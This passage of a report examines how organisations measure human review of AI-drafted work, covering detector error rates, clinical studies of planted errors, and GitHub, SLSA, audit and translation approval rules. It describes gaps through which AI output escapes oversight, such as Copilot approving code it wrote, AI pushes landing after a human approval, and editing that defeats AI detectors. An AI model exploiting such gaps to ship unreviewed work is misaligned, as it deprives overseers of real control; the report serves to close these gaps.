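Hazra and colleagues then ran the edited AI abstracts through Pangram, a commercial detector. Pangram no longer labelled 18% of the abstracts as AI when participants hadn't known the source, and 23% when they had, but the difference was not statistically significant. They also write that disclosure increased editing, which contradicts their own averages. It is safer to conclude that disclosure had no clear effect on how much people edited AI abstracts or on how often the edited abstracts escaped detection.

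Abstracts that people had edited more were clearly more likely to lose the AI label. A detector therefore in effect applies a cutoff for editing that nobody chose. About a fifth of these AI drafts would have dropped out of an organisation's AI total, and nobody could have said how much editing it took to remove them.

### How the errors change a total

Shan and colleagues also published a confusion matrix, a table showing how often a detector gives each label to each kind of text. The matrix is for the style model, not EditLens.

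| True class | Labelled human | Labelled AI-edited | Labelled AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 74.5% | 19.1% | 6.4% |
| AI-edited | 31.9% | 62.6% | 5.5% |
| AI-generated | 5.0% | 5.8% | 89.2% |

Suppose an organisation has 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are human, 300 AI-edited and 500 AI-generated. The number that the detector labels human is

0.745 × 200 + 0.319 × 300 + 0.050 × 500 = 270

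The same calculation gives 255 outputs labelled AI-edited and 475 labelled AI-generated, so the detector reports 27% human, 25.5% edited and 47.5% generated. This puts the share of work that AI touched at 73% instead of the actual 80%. The detector labels 121 AI-touched outputs as human and 51 human outputs as AI, and these errors partly cancel, leaving the count of AI-touched outputs 70 too low.

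An organisation that knows the matrix can work backwards. The three reported shares give three equations with three unknowns, the true shares, and solving them is called inverting the matrix. For the human share, the solution is

true human = 1.547 × reported human − 0.785 × reported edited − 0.036 × reported generated

With the reported figures, that is 41.8 − 20.0 − 1.7, or about 20%. The other two equations give 30% and 50%. Epidemiologists correct disease rates for imperfect tests in the same way. The method can estimate a total without identifying which outputs the detector got wrong.

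The correction magnifies small errors. If one percentage point of the outputs moves from the human label to the edited label by chance, the estimated edited share rises by 2.3 points. The correction can also give impossible results, such as a human share of −2% when the reported shares are 15% human, 30% edited and 55% generated. A negative share is a sign that the sample is too small or the matrix doesn't fit.

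A matrix that doesn't fit is the more serious problem, because the corrected figures usually look plausible. Suppose staff at the organisation mostly ask for light corrections, so the detector labels 50% of AI-edited outputs as human, instead of 32%, and 44.5% as edited. The detector then reports 32.4% human, 20.1% edited and 47.5% generated. Inverting the published matrix gives 32.7%, 17.5% and 49.9%. The corrected AI share is 67%, no closer to the true 80% than the raw share.

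Error rates can shift even when the authors stay the same. In *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, four AI models each wrote Russian texts for the same 45 tasks under differently worded instructions. The wording of the instructions lowered the scores from three scoring methods and raised those from the fourth. In another test, removing emphasis marks without changing any words flipped a confident AI label to human.

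An organisation can reduce the problem by measuring error rates on its own work. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) did something similar for the web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. From a sample of 5.1 million pages since 2019, they estimated that AI had written or edited about 24% of web pages in August 2026. They used pages from before 2022 to measure how often each detector raised false alarms, and labelled test texts to measure how often it missed AI writing. Their model lets the false-alarm rate vary with language, type of website and length of text, and includes the uncertainty about these rates in the final range. For example, one of their two detectors raised fewer false alarms than the other on government and university sites but more on .com sites.

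Another approach avoids labeling individual texts. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) estimates how often each word appears in known human texts and in known AI texts, then finds the mixture of the two that best explains a whole collection. This works well for estimating totals, but it depends on sample texts that resemble the collection.

### Totals, single outputs and spot checks

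An organisation can use detectors to estimate a total if it has measured their errors on similar work and publishes a range. Detectors aren't reliable enough to label single outputs. In the example of 1,000 outputs, AI had contributed to 121 (45%) of the 270 labelled human. The label for mixed work is especially unreliable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that Pangram's false-alarm rate on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed was much higher when "mixed" labels counted as AI use.

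Mistakes about single works can also hurt people. Visokay and colleagues describe how the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026 after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the organisers have reached no conclusion. Bao and colleagues warn against basing such judgements on their own detector alone.

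An organisation can calculate review coverage without labelling single outputs if it estimates the AI share separately for reviewed and unreviewed outputs. If AI touched 70% of 600 reviewed outputs and 95% of 400 unreviewed ones, then 420 of the 800 AI-touched outputs were reviewed, and coverage is 52.5%. The organisation needs separate error rates for the two groups, because people may have edited the reviewed outputs more, and edited AI drafts are the ones that detectors miss.

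The best use of a detector is to check whether an organisation's tags are complete. If a team treats its 1,000 untagged outputs as human, it can test this by running a detector at a threshold that flagged 1% of its own work from before 2022. About 10 outputs would be flagged if all were human. If the detector flags 60, some AI work is untagged. There would be about 50 untagged AI outputs if the detector catches all AI work, and about 280 if it catches only 19%, as Xu and colleagues' detector did with mixed files.

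The team can better estimate the detector's catch rate by running it on outputs tagged as AI. That rate may be too high for untagged outputs, because work the tagging tools miss, such as text pasted from a chatbot, can differ from work they record.

A person should then trace the 60 flagged outputs through tool logs and ask their submitters about them, since about 10 are probably false alarms. The aim is to find the broken tool or forgotten step, which will also have affected many outputs that the detector didn't flag. A low number of flags is much weaker evidence. If 50 of the 1,000 outputs were AI work and the detector caught 19% of them, it would flag about 19 outputs in all, including false alarms, and the team could easily mistake this for a slightly unlucky run of false alarms.

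## Whether editing an AI draft counts as reviewing it

Authorship determines whether an output belongs in the AI total, but not whether anyone reviewed it. The two questions are easy to confuse when a person has edited an AI draft, because the editor has clearly had some contact with the text. Whether that contact should count as review depends on how review is defined.

### What a review consists of

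In a full review, a person who wrote none of the final version examines all of it against some standard and has the power to reject it.

A reviewer must read the whole final text, which excludes someone who read only the opening pages or who read everything before an AI system made a last change. She must check it against a standard outside the text, such as the source data, a specification or a patient's record, because someone who only asks whether a report reads well can't discover that a figure in it is wrong. She must also have the power to reject the output, since otherwise her objections are advice and it goes out regardless. Finally, she can't have written what she is checking, because people tend to repeat their own mistakes. An editor who misread a log while rewriting a paragraph will probably misread it the same way when she checks the paragraph. Approval rules in software, auditing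 and translation impose this last condition in various forms.

The European Union's rules cover most of this definition. The AI Act's exemption from labelling requires human review or editorial control, and the European Commission (2026) explained both terms in its July guidelines. Human review means "deliberate examination of the substance" by people with relevant knowledge and judgement, and must at least include checking the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, alter or reject the text on substantive grounds. Spell-checking, automated review and cursory approval don't qualify, and a substantive AI change after sign-off voids the exemption.

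Those paragraphs don't require the reviewer to be someone other than the author. A journalist who rewrites half of an AI article and checks every fact in the other half could satisfy the Commission. But oversight statistics must count her work as an author's own check (reading and correcting by someone who also contributed content), separately from independent review.

The condition on authorship has an awkward result. A reviewer who corrects a wrong date has written part of the output, so her review no longer counts as independent, though it would have if she had missed the error. To avoid this, she can send the correction back to the author and then approve the new version, or a colleague can check the words she changed.

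The other difficult case is a person who asks an AI system for a report, reads it carefully and changes nothing. Her review can count as independent because she wrote none of the report. But if she named the wrong dataset in her request, she may not notice the error, because she expects to see that dataset in the report. The organisation should record with the review that the reviewer also gave the instructions, so that an auditor can identify such cases.

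### The argument for counting an edit

The case for treating an edit as a review has three steps:

1. She changed the draft, so she read it.
2. She read it, so she judged all of it.
3. She judged all of it, so she reviewed it.

Some software already treats editing as evidence of review. Labrador CMS, a publishing system for news sites, logs each time a journalist edits AI-drafted text, and its makers offer the log as the audit trail that supports a publisher's claim to the European exemption. The log would include a journalist who corrected two spellings, which falls short of the Commission's standard, but not one who checked every fact and found nothing to change.

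Suppose someone opens a ten-page AI report, fixes a misspelt word in the second paragraph and sends the report on. Her edit shows only that she reached one word on the first page. She may not even have read the sentence, since word processors underline spelling mistakes. A small edit to a long document therefore does not show that the editor read the document.

Some systems try to strengthen that step by forcing an edit. Draft One, from the police-equipment company Axon, writes police reports from body-camera audio. According to Police Magazine, each draft contains placeholders that the officer has to fill in or remove, which Axon describes as a control to ensure proofreading. The digital rights group EFF points out that an officer can quickly delete them. Westword (2025) describes a stricter option, which not every department uses, in which the software inserts a nonsensical sentence that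 the officer must find and delete before filing.

A nonsense sentence planted in the AI draft is a much better test of review than a voluntary edit, because the department knows in advance where the fault is. An officer who leaves the sentence in has not read the report carefully. Deleting it is weaker evidence of careful reading, because nonsense stands out even to someone skimming, while a "yeah" that the AI system mistook for agreement looks like the rest of the report.

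A deep rewrite of one section is stronger evidence of review, because the editor has certainly worked on the text. When AI drafts notes from recordings of consultations, doctors edit the assessment and plan section most heavily, according to the research summarised in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. A doctor might rewrite the whole plan but leave unchanged a medical history that wrongly states that the patient takes no blood thinners. The edit distance for the whole note could easily pass 30%, but it would not show whether the doctor had checked the history.

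A clinician who leaves the history unchanged in an AI-drafted note may have read it and thought it was fine, or she may have skipped it because that section is usually right. Concentrating on the part where mistakes matter most is often sensible. But her edits would look the same in either case, so they can't show that she judged the whole note.

Sometimes an editor does judge the whole draft. She may compare every line of an AI report with the test logs, but misread one row and change a correct "version 3.1" to "version 3.0". The report is now wrong because of her edit, and only she has examined the new text. The last step of the argument therefore fails, because even a thorough edit creates text that nobody independent has examined.

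Finally, a reader might compare all ten pages with the logs, find no mistakes and approve the report unchanged. If she can reject it, she has done everything a review requires, but a system that counts edits would credit the person who fixed the spelling mistake and not her. Such a system also gives staff a reason to make pointless changes. As AI drafts improve and need fewer corrections, the system's coverage figure would fall even if people read as carefully as before.

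### Doctors and drafts with planted errors

Researchers can test whether people who edit a draft also judge it. They can put errors into AI drafts, let people edit the drafts, and check which errors remain.

Biro and colleagues (2025) did this in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, with 20 primary-care doctors from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Each doctor saw 18 messages from fictitious patients with AI-drafted replies, and could change a reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists:

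- a typing error in the name of a medicine
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

On average, the 20 doctors in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* missed two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. For each faulty draft, at least 13 doctors missed the error, and 7 to 9 (35% to 45%) sent the draft without any edits.

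Those figures also show that some doctors edited a draft without correcting its error. For any one faulty message, at most 9 doctors sent the draft untouched, so at least 11 edited it. At most 7 corrected the error, so at least 4 doctors, and at least 36% of those who edited, sent an edited reply that still contained it. Across the four messages, the share of edited replies that kept the error averaged between about 39% and 49%.

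An organisation that counted an edit as a review would have recorded all of those replies as reviewed. The doctors probably did read them, because a reply to a patient is short enough that anyone who changes part of it is likely to see the rest. So the doctors in this experiment seem to have read the replies without reliably judging them.

Two of the errors were omissions. Hazra and colleagues distinguish between accepting wrong information from an AI system and failing to notice a problem that the system missed. Omissions are likely to be harder for an editor to catch than wrong statements, because her attention is on the words in front of her. *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare, makes the same point that a person has to recognise what is absent to find an omission.

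Fourteen of the 18 drafts were free of serious errors, and Biro and colleagues suggest that this reliability may have lowered the doctors' vigilance. In the survey afterwards, 90% of them said they trusted the drafts and 75% considered them safe to use. The pattern fits automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount contrary information. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

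The experiment shows that an edited draft can still contain a serious error. It was small, though, and the 20 doctors may have been less careful than they would be at work because no real patient was at risk. They all did the same task, so the results can't show whether a second doctor reading the replies would have caught more errors.

### Longer notes and heavier edits

Hospital notes are longer than replies to patients, and doctors change more of them. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, studied the part of a discharge summary that recounts a patient's stay. For each of 100 admissions, they had an AI draft and the text the patient's own doctors had written. Ten resident doctors edited both without knowing which was which. The residents had ten minutes to study each patient's record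 and three minutes to improve each text.

The residents changed 31.5% of the average AI draft, measured by normalised edit distance, which exceeds the 20% threshold in Anthropic's metrics for Claude Code. Eight senior doctors then compared the edited versions in pairs, again without knowing their origin. In 129 of 200 comparisons, they found the two texts equally free of made-up or mistaken statements. They preferred the text that began with a doctor in 52 and the text that began with AI in 19.

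Most of the differences were slight, and the residents had only three minutes to edit. The senior doctors saw only edited versions, so we can't tell how many errors the residents removed. The AI tool worked from summaries of summaries, which often put events in the wrong order, and Small and colleagues expect newer models to avoid this. Even so, the result suggests that a large edit distance doesn't prove review, because the residents rewrote nearly a third of the text and it still had more mistakes than the comparison texts.

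*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports a Seoul study in which six emergency doctors wrote discharge notes for 50 cases by hand and, after an hour's break, edited AI drafts for the same cases. One draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors removed the false statement, and the least experienced left it in.

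Three other doctors scored the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how they had been written.

| Average score | Handwritten note | Unedited AI draft | Edited AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Completeness | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| Conciseness | 4.11 | 3.98 | 4.23 |

The editors made the drafts shorter and, on these scores, slightly less correct and less complete. This is weak evidence that editing does harm, because the raters agreed poorly on correctness, and the gaps in correctness and completeness were no longer significant when Song and colleagues used only each rater's first 50 cases. But it suggests that an organisation can't assume an edited draft is better than the AI system's original.

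Editing clearly improved AI drafts in a Kyoto trial. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, randomly assigned eye doctors either to edit AI drafts or to write from a template, and 17 completed the work. Specialists rated the discharge summaries 7.8 out of 10 when doctors edited the AI draft, 6.0 when the draft was left unedited, and 6.9 when doctors wrote from the template. The referrals scored 8.0, 5.3 and 6.8 respectively. Only one specialist rated each case, so the scores may partly reflect individual taste.

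Draft quality may explain why the two hospitals got different results. The Kyoto system used a small general-purpose model to fill in templates, which left the editors plenty to fix. The Seoul system was trained on hundreds of selected discharge cases from the same hospital, and its unedited drafts already scored higher than the doctors' own notes on correctness and completeness.

Other findings are also more favorable to editors. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) describes a pilot in which radiologists worked from simulated AI drafts, some with errors deliberately added. Their error rates did not differ significantly from those with the usual way of working, but the pilot had only about 30 reports in a group and could easily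 have missed a real difference.

*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a teaching platform that plants small, realistic bugs in AI-written programs for students to find and repair. Students get feedback with each bug, which helps them learn but limits what the exercise can show about oversight. A developer who tidies an agent's code before merging it often has no sign that anything is wrong, and her edits may be nowhere near the bug.

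### Editors who look harder than approvers

A good argument for counting edits as review is that an editor may spend twenty minutes in a document, while the colleague who formally approves it may click a button after ten seconds. Statistics that count only the click understate how much attention people give to AI work and reward the wrong team.

Records of real edits support the claim that editors engage with substance. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* analysed changes to AI-drafted notes from 200 consultations. The most common changes concerned orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%), prescriptions (27.3%) and diagnoses (25.9%). Changes to language style were much rarer (7.2%). These doctors were mostly correcting and adding facts rather than just proofreading.

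A person who does none of the writing can still be influenced by an AI system. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The radiologists were responding to advice, not approving a finished document, but a reviewer who starts from an AI system's conclusions could go wrong in the same way.

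The reply is right that edits contain information about human attention and that an approval may contain none, but this doesn't make an edit a review. A colleague who approves a document without reading it hasn't reviewed it either, and her approval shouldn't be counted. The fair comparison is between a careful editor and a careful second reader. None of these experiments made it, so the case for the second reader rests on the reasoning about repeated mistakes, not on measured error rates.

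Where editing is routine, counting every edit as a review is misleading, and so is counting none. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that, in pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians almost always needed to edit a draft before sending it. If a hospital counts edits as reviews, nearly every reply it sends from an AI draft counts as reviewed, including those with errors like the ones Biro and colleagues planted. If it ignores edits, a clinic that corrects every draft looks the same in its statistics as one that corrects none.

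### Recording the author's own check separately

An organisation can avoid both results by recording the author's own check as a separate category. Each AI-produced output then goes under one of four headings: independent review, author's own check only, edited with no check recorded, or neither edited nor checked.

| What happened | Category |
|---|---|
| Someone fixed one spelling mistake in a ten-page report | Edited, no check recorded |
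| Someone rewrote one section and did not confirm that she had examined the rest | Edited, no check recorded |
| An editor compared the whole report with the logs and introduced a new error | Author's own check only |
| A reader with power to reject compared the whole report with the logs and changed nothing | Independent review, with a note if she gave the instructions |
| A colleague clicked approve without opening the file | Neither edited nor checked |

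Review coverage then counts only independent reviews. The organisation publishes the author's own checks beside it, for example as "35% independently reviewed, and a further 40% checked only by someone who helped write them". Readers can see which definition the headline figure uses, and those who think a careful editor is as good as a second person can add the two figures. An output that has had both kinds of check is included only in the independently reviewed figure, to avoid counting it twice.

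To earn the label "author's own check", a person has to do more than edit. She should record which version she examined and what she compared it with, such as the logs, the patient's record or the results of a test. This takes a minute and gives an auditor much more to verify than a bare declaration does. Officers who use Axon's Draft One sign a statement that they have reviewed the report and made the necessary edits, but EFF found that the software doesn't keep the first draft, so nobody can later see what an officer changed. Axon had also disclosed a bug that, on at least three occasions, let officers bypass the safeguards against submitting AI-generated reports unread.

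Staff may still tick the box without doing the check, just as approvers can click without reading. A separate category limits the damage, because a careless tick raises the figure for authors' own checks but not review coverage. Managers can also use the category to decide where scarce reviewing time should go, sending a second reader first to outputs that nobody has checked, then to those checked only by someone who helped write them.

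Both kinds of check apply to a particular version. If an AI system later makes a substantive change, the check should lapse, as the exemption does under the European Commission guidelines, and the output should count as unchecked until a person has examined the new text.

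## Rules that keep authors from approving their own work

Software teams, auditors and translators had rules about who may approve a piece of work long before AI systems began drafting such work. An organisation can borrow these rules to decide which approvals count as independent review. Not all of them cover AI authors, so the same edit can be acceptable under one rule and not under another.

### Who may approve a pull request on GitHub

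According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, the author of a pull request can't approve it, and a person who assigns a task to GitHub's Copilot can't approve the pull request that Copilot opens in response.

GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes this second rule differently. The person who asked Copilot for the work may approve its pull request, but her approval doesn't count toward the number the project requires, so someone else must approve it too. Under either description, her approval alone isn't enough to merge the change. But under GitHub's, the project's history can include her approval, and an organisation that counts approvals without checking who gave them would count it as an independent review.

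The rule against approving a change you requested is stricter than the definition of independent review, because the person who requested a change may have written none of it. It is still a sensible safeguard, since without it one person could request a change and approve it with nobody else involved.

GitHub describes the rule only for Copilot. If a developer runs another company's agent on her computer and opens the pull request from her own account, she is its author and can't approve it. If the agent opens the pull request from its own account, these rules don't stop her from approving it, so her team would need its own rule to prevent that.

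These limits on approval matter only where a project requires approvals. GitHub's *About protected branches* explains that, by default, this requirement doesn't apply to people with administrator rights, though a project can choose to include them. A company therefore can't assume that every merged change was reviewed, even if its rules require review.

The approver may not be a person either. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot's approval count toward the required number, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had announced that Copilot could review pull requests opened by bots, including its own coding agent. The announcement about approvals mentions no exception for that agent's work, so a project that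 enabled all of these options might merge code that Copilot both wrote and approved. Review coverage should count only approvals from people, which requires recording the type of account that gave each approval.

### Approvals that later changes make out of date

GitHub has two optional settings for dealing with changes that arrive after an approval.

With one setting turned on, GitHub saves the diff that a reviewer approved. If the diff later changes, GitHub cancels the approval and blocks the merge until someone approves again. Without this setting, a developer can get approval for one version and merge another, and an attacker can slip in dangerous code just before the merge. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends turning the setting on, as does Google's *Security Recommendations* for open-source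 projects.

The other setting requires approval of the latest push (the most recent upload of commits to the pull request) from someone other than the person who pushed it. Earlier approvals remain valid, so if a project requires two approvals, one of them can be for an earlier version. GitHub suggests this setting as a compromise for complex pull requests with many reviewers, but says dismissing earlier approvals is safer for projects worried about someone adding unapproved content.

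These settings matter more now that AI systems can revise a person's pull request directly. GitHub's *Ask @copilot to make changes to a pull request* (March 2026) announced that users can mention Copilot in a comment to have it fix failing tests or respond to a reviewer. Copilot now pushes its changes to the same pull request. Previously, it opened a separate one on top, which kept its changes apart from what people had already approved.

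### SLSA and the two trusted persons

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a security standard for showing how software was made. At Level 4 of the four levels in *Source*, the part that covers source code, two or more trusted persons must agree to every change to a protected branch before it goes in. Either one trusted person uploads the change and another reviews it, or two trusted persons review it. The requirement applies to the final version, so people must also review any changes made during the review.

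The standard defines a trusted person as a human the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. A Copilot approval would therefore not help a project reach Level 4, even if GitHub accepts it.

Under the definition, the number of reviewers AI-written code needs depends, oddly, on which account uploads it. Suppose an agent writes 300 lines. If a developer uploads them from her own account, she counts as one of the two trusted persons, and only one colleague needs to review them. If the agent uploads them from its own account, the uploader isn't a person, so two people must review them. The developer who asked for the code can be one of the two, since SLSA has no rule like GitHub's against the requester approving it.

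SLSA also lets an organisation permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from a policy, including the one on two-person review. Its examples are bots that move code between projects and Dependabot, which updates the outside packages that a project uses. The exemption suits programs with narrow, predictable jobs, but it is a poor fit for a coding agent, whose output depends on whatever one person asks it to do. SLSA requires that nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's identity or codebase, but this condition doesn't clearly cover the instructions that people give it. A company could therefore argue that its coding agent qualifies, let it merge unreviewed code, and still claim Level 4. Readers could learn very little from that claim about how much of the company's AI work is reviewed.

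SLSA reviews can be narrower than a full review, because the standard only recommends that they cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code. An organisation that relies on them should find out what its reviewers checked.

### Names and dates in audit files

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of US public companies. Its standard on audit records, *AS 1215*, requires the files to be clear enough for an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job to determine who performed the work, the date they completed it, who reviewed it, and the date of the review. The amended text, which takes effect on 15 December 2026, keeps these requirements.

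AS 1215 requires records that let an outsider see whether the person who did the work and the person who reviewed it were different, but it does not itself require them to be different. An organisation that kept the same records for AI-produced outputs could count independent reviews by finding outputs whose reviewer was not among the people who did the work.

The dates are just as useful. If a person reviewed a report on 5 March and an AI system revised it on 6 March, the review is out of date, and a program can find every such case by comparing two columns. This works only if the organisation records the AI system's revision as work, with its own date. The standard doesn't mention AI, so an organisation that borrows it has to add that rule.

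In an audit, supervisors must finish their reviews before the report goes out. The firm then has 14 days to assemble the final file, after which nobody may delete anything from it. Anyone who adds to it later must give their name, the date and the reason. An organisation could treat reviews of AI work the same way and record any review done after release as late, not as evidence that somebody checked the work before people relied on it.

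Under PCAOB rules, if the file doesn't show that an auditor did the necessary work, a spoken explanation is not enough to prove it. For review coverage, this would mean that an employee who remembers reading a report last spring can't add it to the reviewed count without a written record from the time.

### Whether a person who corrects a machine translation is its translator or its reviser

Translation is the closest parallel to AI-drafted, human-edited work, because people have corrected machine translations for decades. The main standard for translation services, ISO 17100 (International Organization for Standardization, 2015), has separate names for three ways of examining a translation.

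| ISO 17100 term | What happens | Nearest category for oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Check | The translator examines her own translation | Author's own check |
| Revision | A reviser compares the translation with the original text | Independent review |
| Review | A reviewer reads the translation without comparing it with the original | Partial review, with no outside standard |

The term "review" can mislead anyone collecting statistics, because under ISO 17100 a review doesn't include the comparison with the source text that would reveal a mistranslated figure.

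ISO 17100 requires a second person to revise a translation, according to Balbo's *Planned Revision of ISO 17100*. But the standard excludes post-editing, in which a person corrects raw machine translation. A translator who only uses machine suggestions in her translation software does not count as a post-editor. So if she receives a machine's sentences one at a time as suggestions, her work can fall under the standard and need a second person's revision, but it falls outside the standard if she receives the same sentences as a finished document.

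ISO 18587, the standard for post-editing machine translation (ISO, 2017), defines translator, reviser and post-editor as separate roles, so the person who corrects a machine translation is officially neither translator nor reviser. Its production clauses cover the post-editor's tasks and then a final verification, in which a project manager confirms that the work meets its specifications. It has no separate clause for revision by a second person.

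Balbo reports a continuing debate over whether post-editing is equivalent to revision or is a first translation that nobody has revised. The argument for revision is that a person has compared the machine's translation with the original, so the translator and the checker are different. The argument for first translation is that the post-editor decides the final wording, and nobody else checks what she wrote.

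Where a reviser has changed a translation, it is better for oversight statistics to count her comparison with the original as an author checking her own work. If she changes nothing and can reject the translation, the comparison can count as independent review.

ISO seems to be moving in the same direction. In September, DIN (2026), the German standards body, published the draft replacement for ISO 18587, which has separate clauses for post-editing and revision. Whether every job will need both depends on the final text. Public consultation on the German version ended on 11 November (DIN, 2026). The draft also changes "machine translation output" in the standard's title to "non-human translation output", which also covers text from large language models.

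### Three sequences under these rules

Suppose Lena and Omar work on a project that requires one approval for each pull request and has left GitHub's optional settings off.

**AI drafts, a person edits, and the same person approves.** Lena asks Copilot for a new function. Copilot opens a pull request, and she rewrites a few lines and approves it. GitHub doesn't count her approval because she asked for the work. If she had used an agent on her own computer and opened the pull request herself, GitHub would bar her from approving it because she would be its author. The change also fails SLSA Level 4 because only one trusted person has agreed to it. An audit-style record would list her under both "performed" and "reviewed".

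In translation, this sequence is ordinary post-editing. ISO 18587:2017 appears to allow it, with a project manager verifying the work at the end.

**An earlier approval can stand after AI revises a person's draft.** If Lena writes a report, signs it off and then has an AI system tighten the wording, many document systems would keep her sign-off. GitHub wouldn't let Lena approve her own work, but it allows a similar case. If Omar approves Lena's pull request, an automated test then fails, and Lena asks Copilot to fix it, Omar's approval still counts after Copilot pushes 40 new lines, so the project can merge code that no person has read.

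GitHub's rule against authors approving their own pull requests doesn't prevent this merge, because Omar isn't the author. Either of the optional settings would prevent it. SLSA Level 4 also prohibits it, and an audit-style record would show a review dated before the last change.

ISO 17100 protects less well against late changes. It defines proofreading as examining the revised translation and applying corrections before printing, so the proofreader can change words after the reviser has finished.

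If the project has turned on Copilot approvals, Copilot might approve its own 40 lines after GitHub has dismissed Omar's out-of-date approval. GitHub also cancels Copilot's approval when new commits arrive, but anyone can ask Copilot for a new one.

Lena asks Copilot for a 200-line change. Omar reads it, corrects one line himself and approves it. He didn't open the pull request or ask Copilot for it, so neither of GitHub's bars applies to him. His approval came after his edit, so it isn't out of date. Only the setting that requires someone else to approve the latest push would stop him, because he made that push.

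Even that setting can fail. Suppose Omar rewrites half of the change, Copilot then pushes a small fix for a failing test, and Omar approves. The latest push is Copilot's, so as GitHub describes the setting, Omar's approval is enough, even though nobody else has read the 100 lines he wrote. SLSA Level 4 would still require a second trusted person to agree to the final version, but GitHub's settings don't check for this.

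| Rule | AI drafts, Lena edits and approves | Omar approves Lena's draft, then AI revises it | AI drafts for Lena, Omar edits one line and approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub's bar on authors and requesters | Stopped | Allowed | Allowed |
| GitHub's dismissal of out-of-date approvals (optional) | Allowed | Stopped | Allowed |
| GitHub's rule on the latest push (optional) | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped, unless AI pushes again after Omar |
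| SLSA Level 4 | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped until a second person agrees to the final version |
| Names and dates, as in AS 1215 | Same name twice | Review is older than the last change | Visible only if the record includes Omar's edit |

The third sequence is the hardest to catch, but the second is more dangerous because no person has seen the AI's final text. In the third, Omar corrected only one line and may have given the other 199 a proper independent review. Under a strict count, his approval still isn't independent.

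A reviewer can avoid approving his own work by asking Copilot for the correction in a comment and then approving the new version. But if his comment gives the exact replacement line, he is the author of that line even though Copilot typed it.

### Delay and missing colleagues

Rules that require a second person's approval cause delays. A developer may wait days for a colleague to look at a pull request, according to *The End of Code Review* (2026), which proposes replacing human approval with an automated sign-off. AI agents would produce test results, security scans and an account of their reasoning for every change, and people would step in when an agent is uncertain or the stakes are high.

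Those checks would probably catch some faults that a tired colleague would miss, and they would take much less time. But a team that adopts the proposal should expect its review coverage to fall, because an automated sign-off isn't a review by a person. The team can publish the share of work with an automated sign-off as a separate figure. The proposal also relies on the agent to judge when it is uncertain, so people would never see a mistake it made confidently.

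Human review may take more effort for AI work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. Rules that cancel out-of-date approvals add further rounds, some of them unnecessary. For example, GitHub may cancel an approval because someone else merged a related change, even if nobody has touched the pull request.

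*Who Pays the Review Cost?* describes another study, which found that many AI-generated pull requests get no review. When people do get involved, they often steer the agent instead of independently reviewing its code. GitHub bars the person who first asked Copilot for a change from approving it, but the rule doesn't mention a colleague who steers the work through a dozen later comments. That colleague may have shaped the result more than the requester did. An organisation could record both as people who gave instructions.

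A rule against authors approving their own work can block a one-person team's changes indefinitely. *Advise that Approvers cannot approve their own Merge Requests*, a user's 2017 request to GitLab, describes how this happens when a project requires one approval and its only approver is the author. On GitHub, the owner can get around the rule by merging without approval, and a project can now let Copilot's approval meet the requirement. Both options let work continue, but neither gives the change an independent human review.

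Requirements in some standards depend on team size. The first level of OpenSSF's *Open Source Project Security Baseline* (2026) suits any project, while the second is for code projects with at least two maintainers. ISO 17100, by contrast, applies in full to translation providers of any size, including individuals. A freelancer can pay another translator to do the revision, as long as she keeps full responsibility for the result.

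An organisation without a second person can report exactly that. Suppose a consultant working alone produces 40 AI-drafted reports in a quarter. She compares 36 of them with their sources and corrects them, and she pays an outside expert to review 5 of those 36 before they go to clients. The expert writes none of the text and can reject a report. Her figures are:

- independently reviewed: 5 of 40, or 12.5%
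- author's own check only: 31 of 40, or 77.5%
- no check recorded: 4 of 40, or 10%

She should not report 36 of 40 (90%) as reviewed, or leave out the reports that had no second reader, which would make coverage 5 of 5 (100%). She can explain that she works alone, so that readers don't mistake a low figure for carelessness.

When the consultant hires a colleague and starts requiring a second reader, the new rule shouldn't change how she describes her old work. Under SLSA, a project can claim a control only from the first version that the control protected, and if the control lapses, the claim has to start again from a later version. Review figures could follow the same principle, with the rule's start date printed beside them.

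## How each counting rule changes the coverage figure

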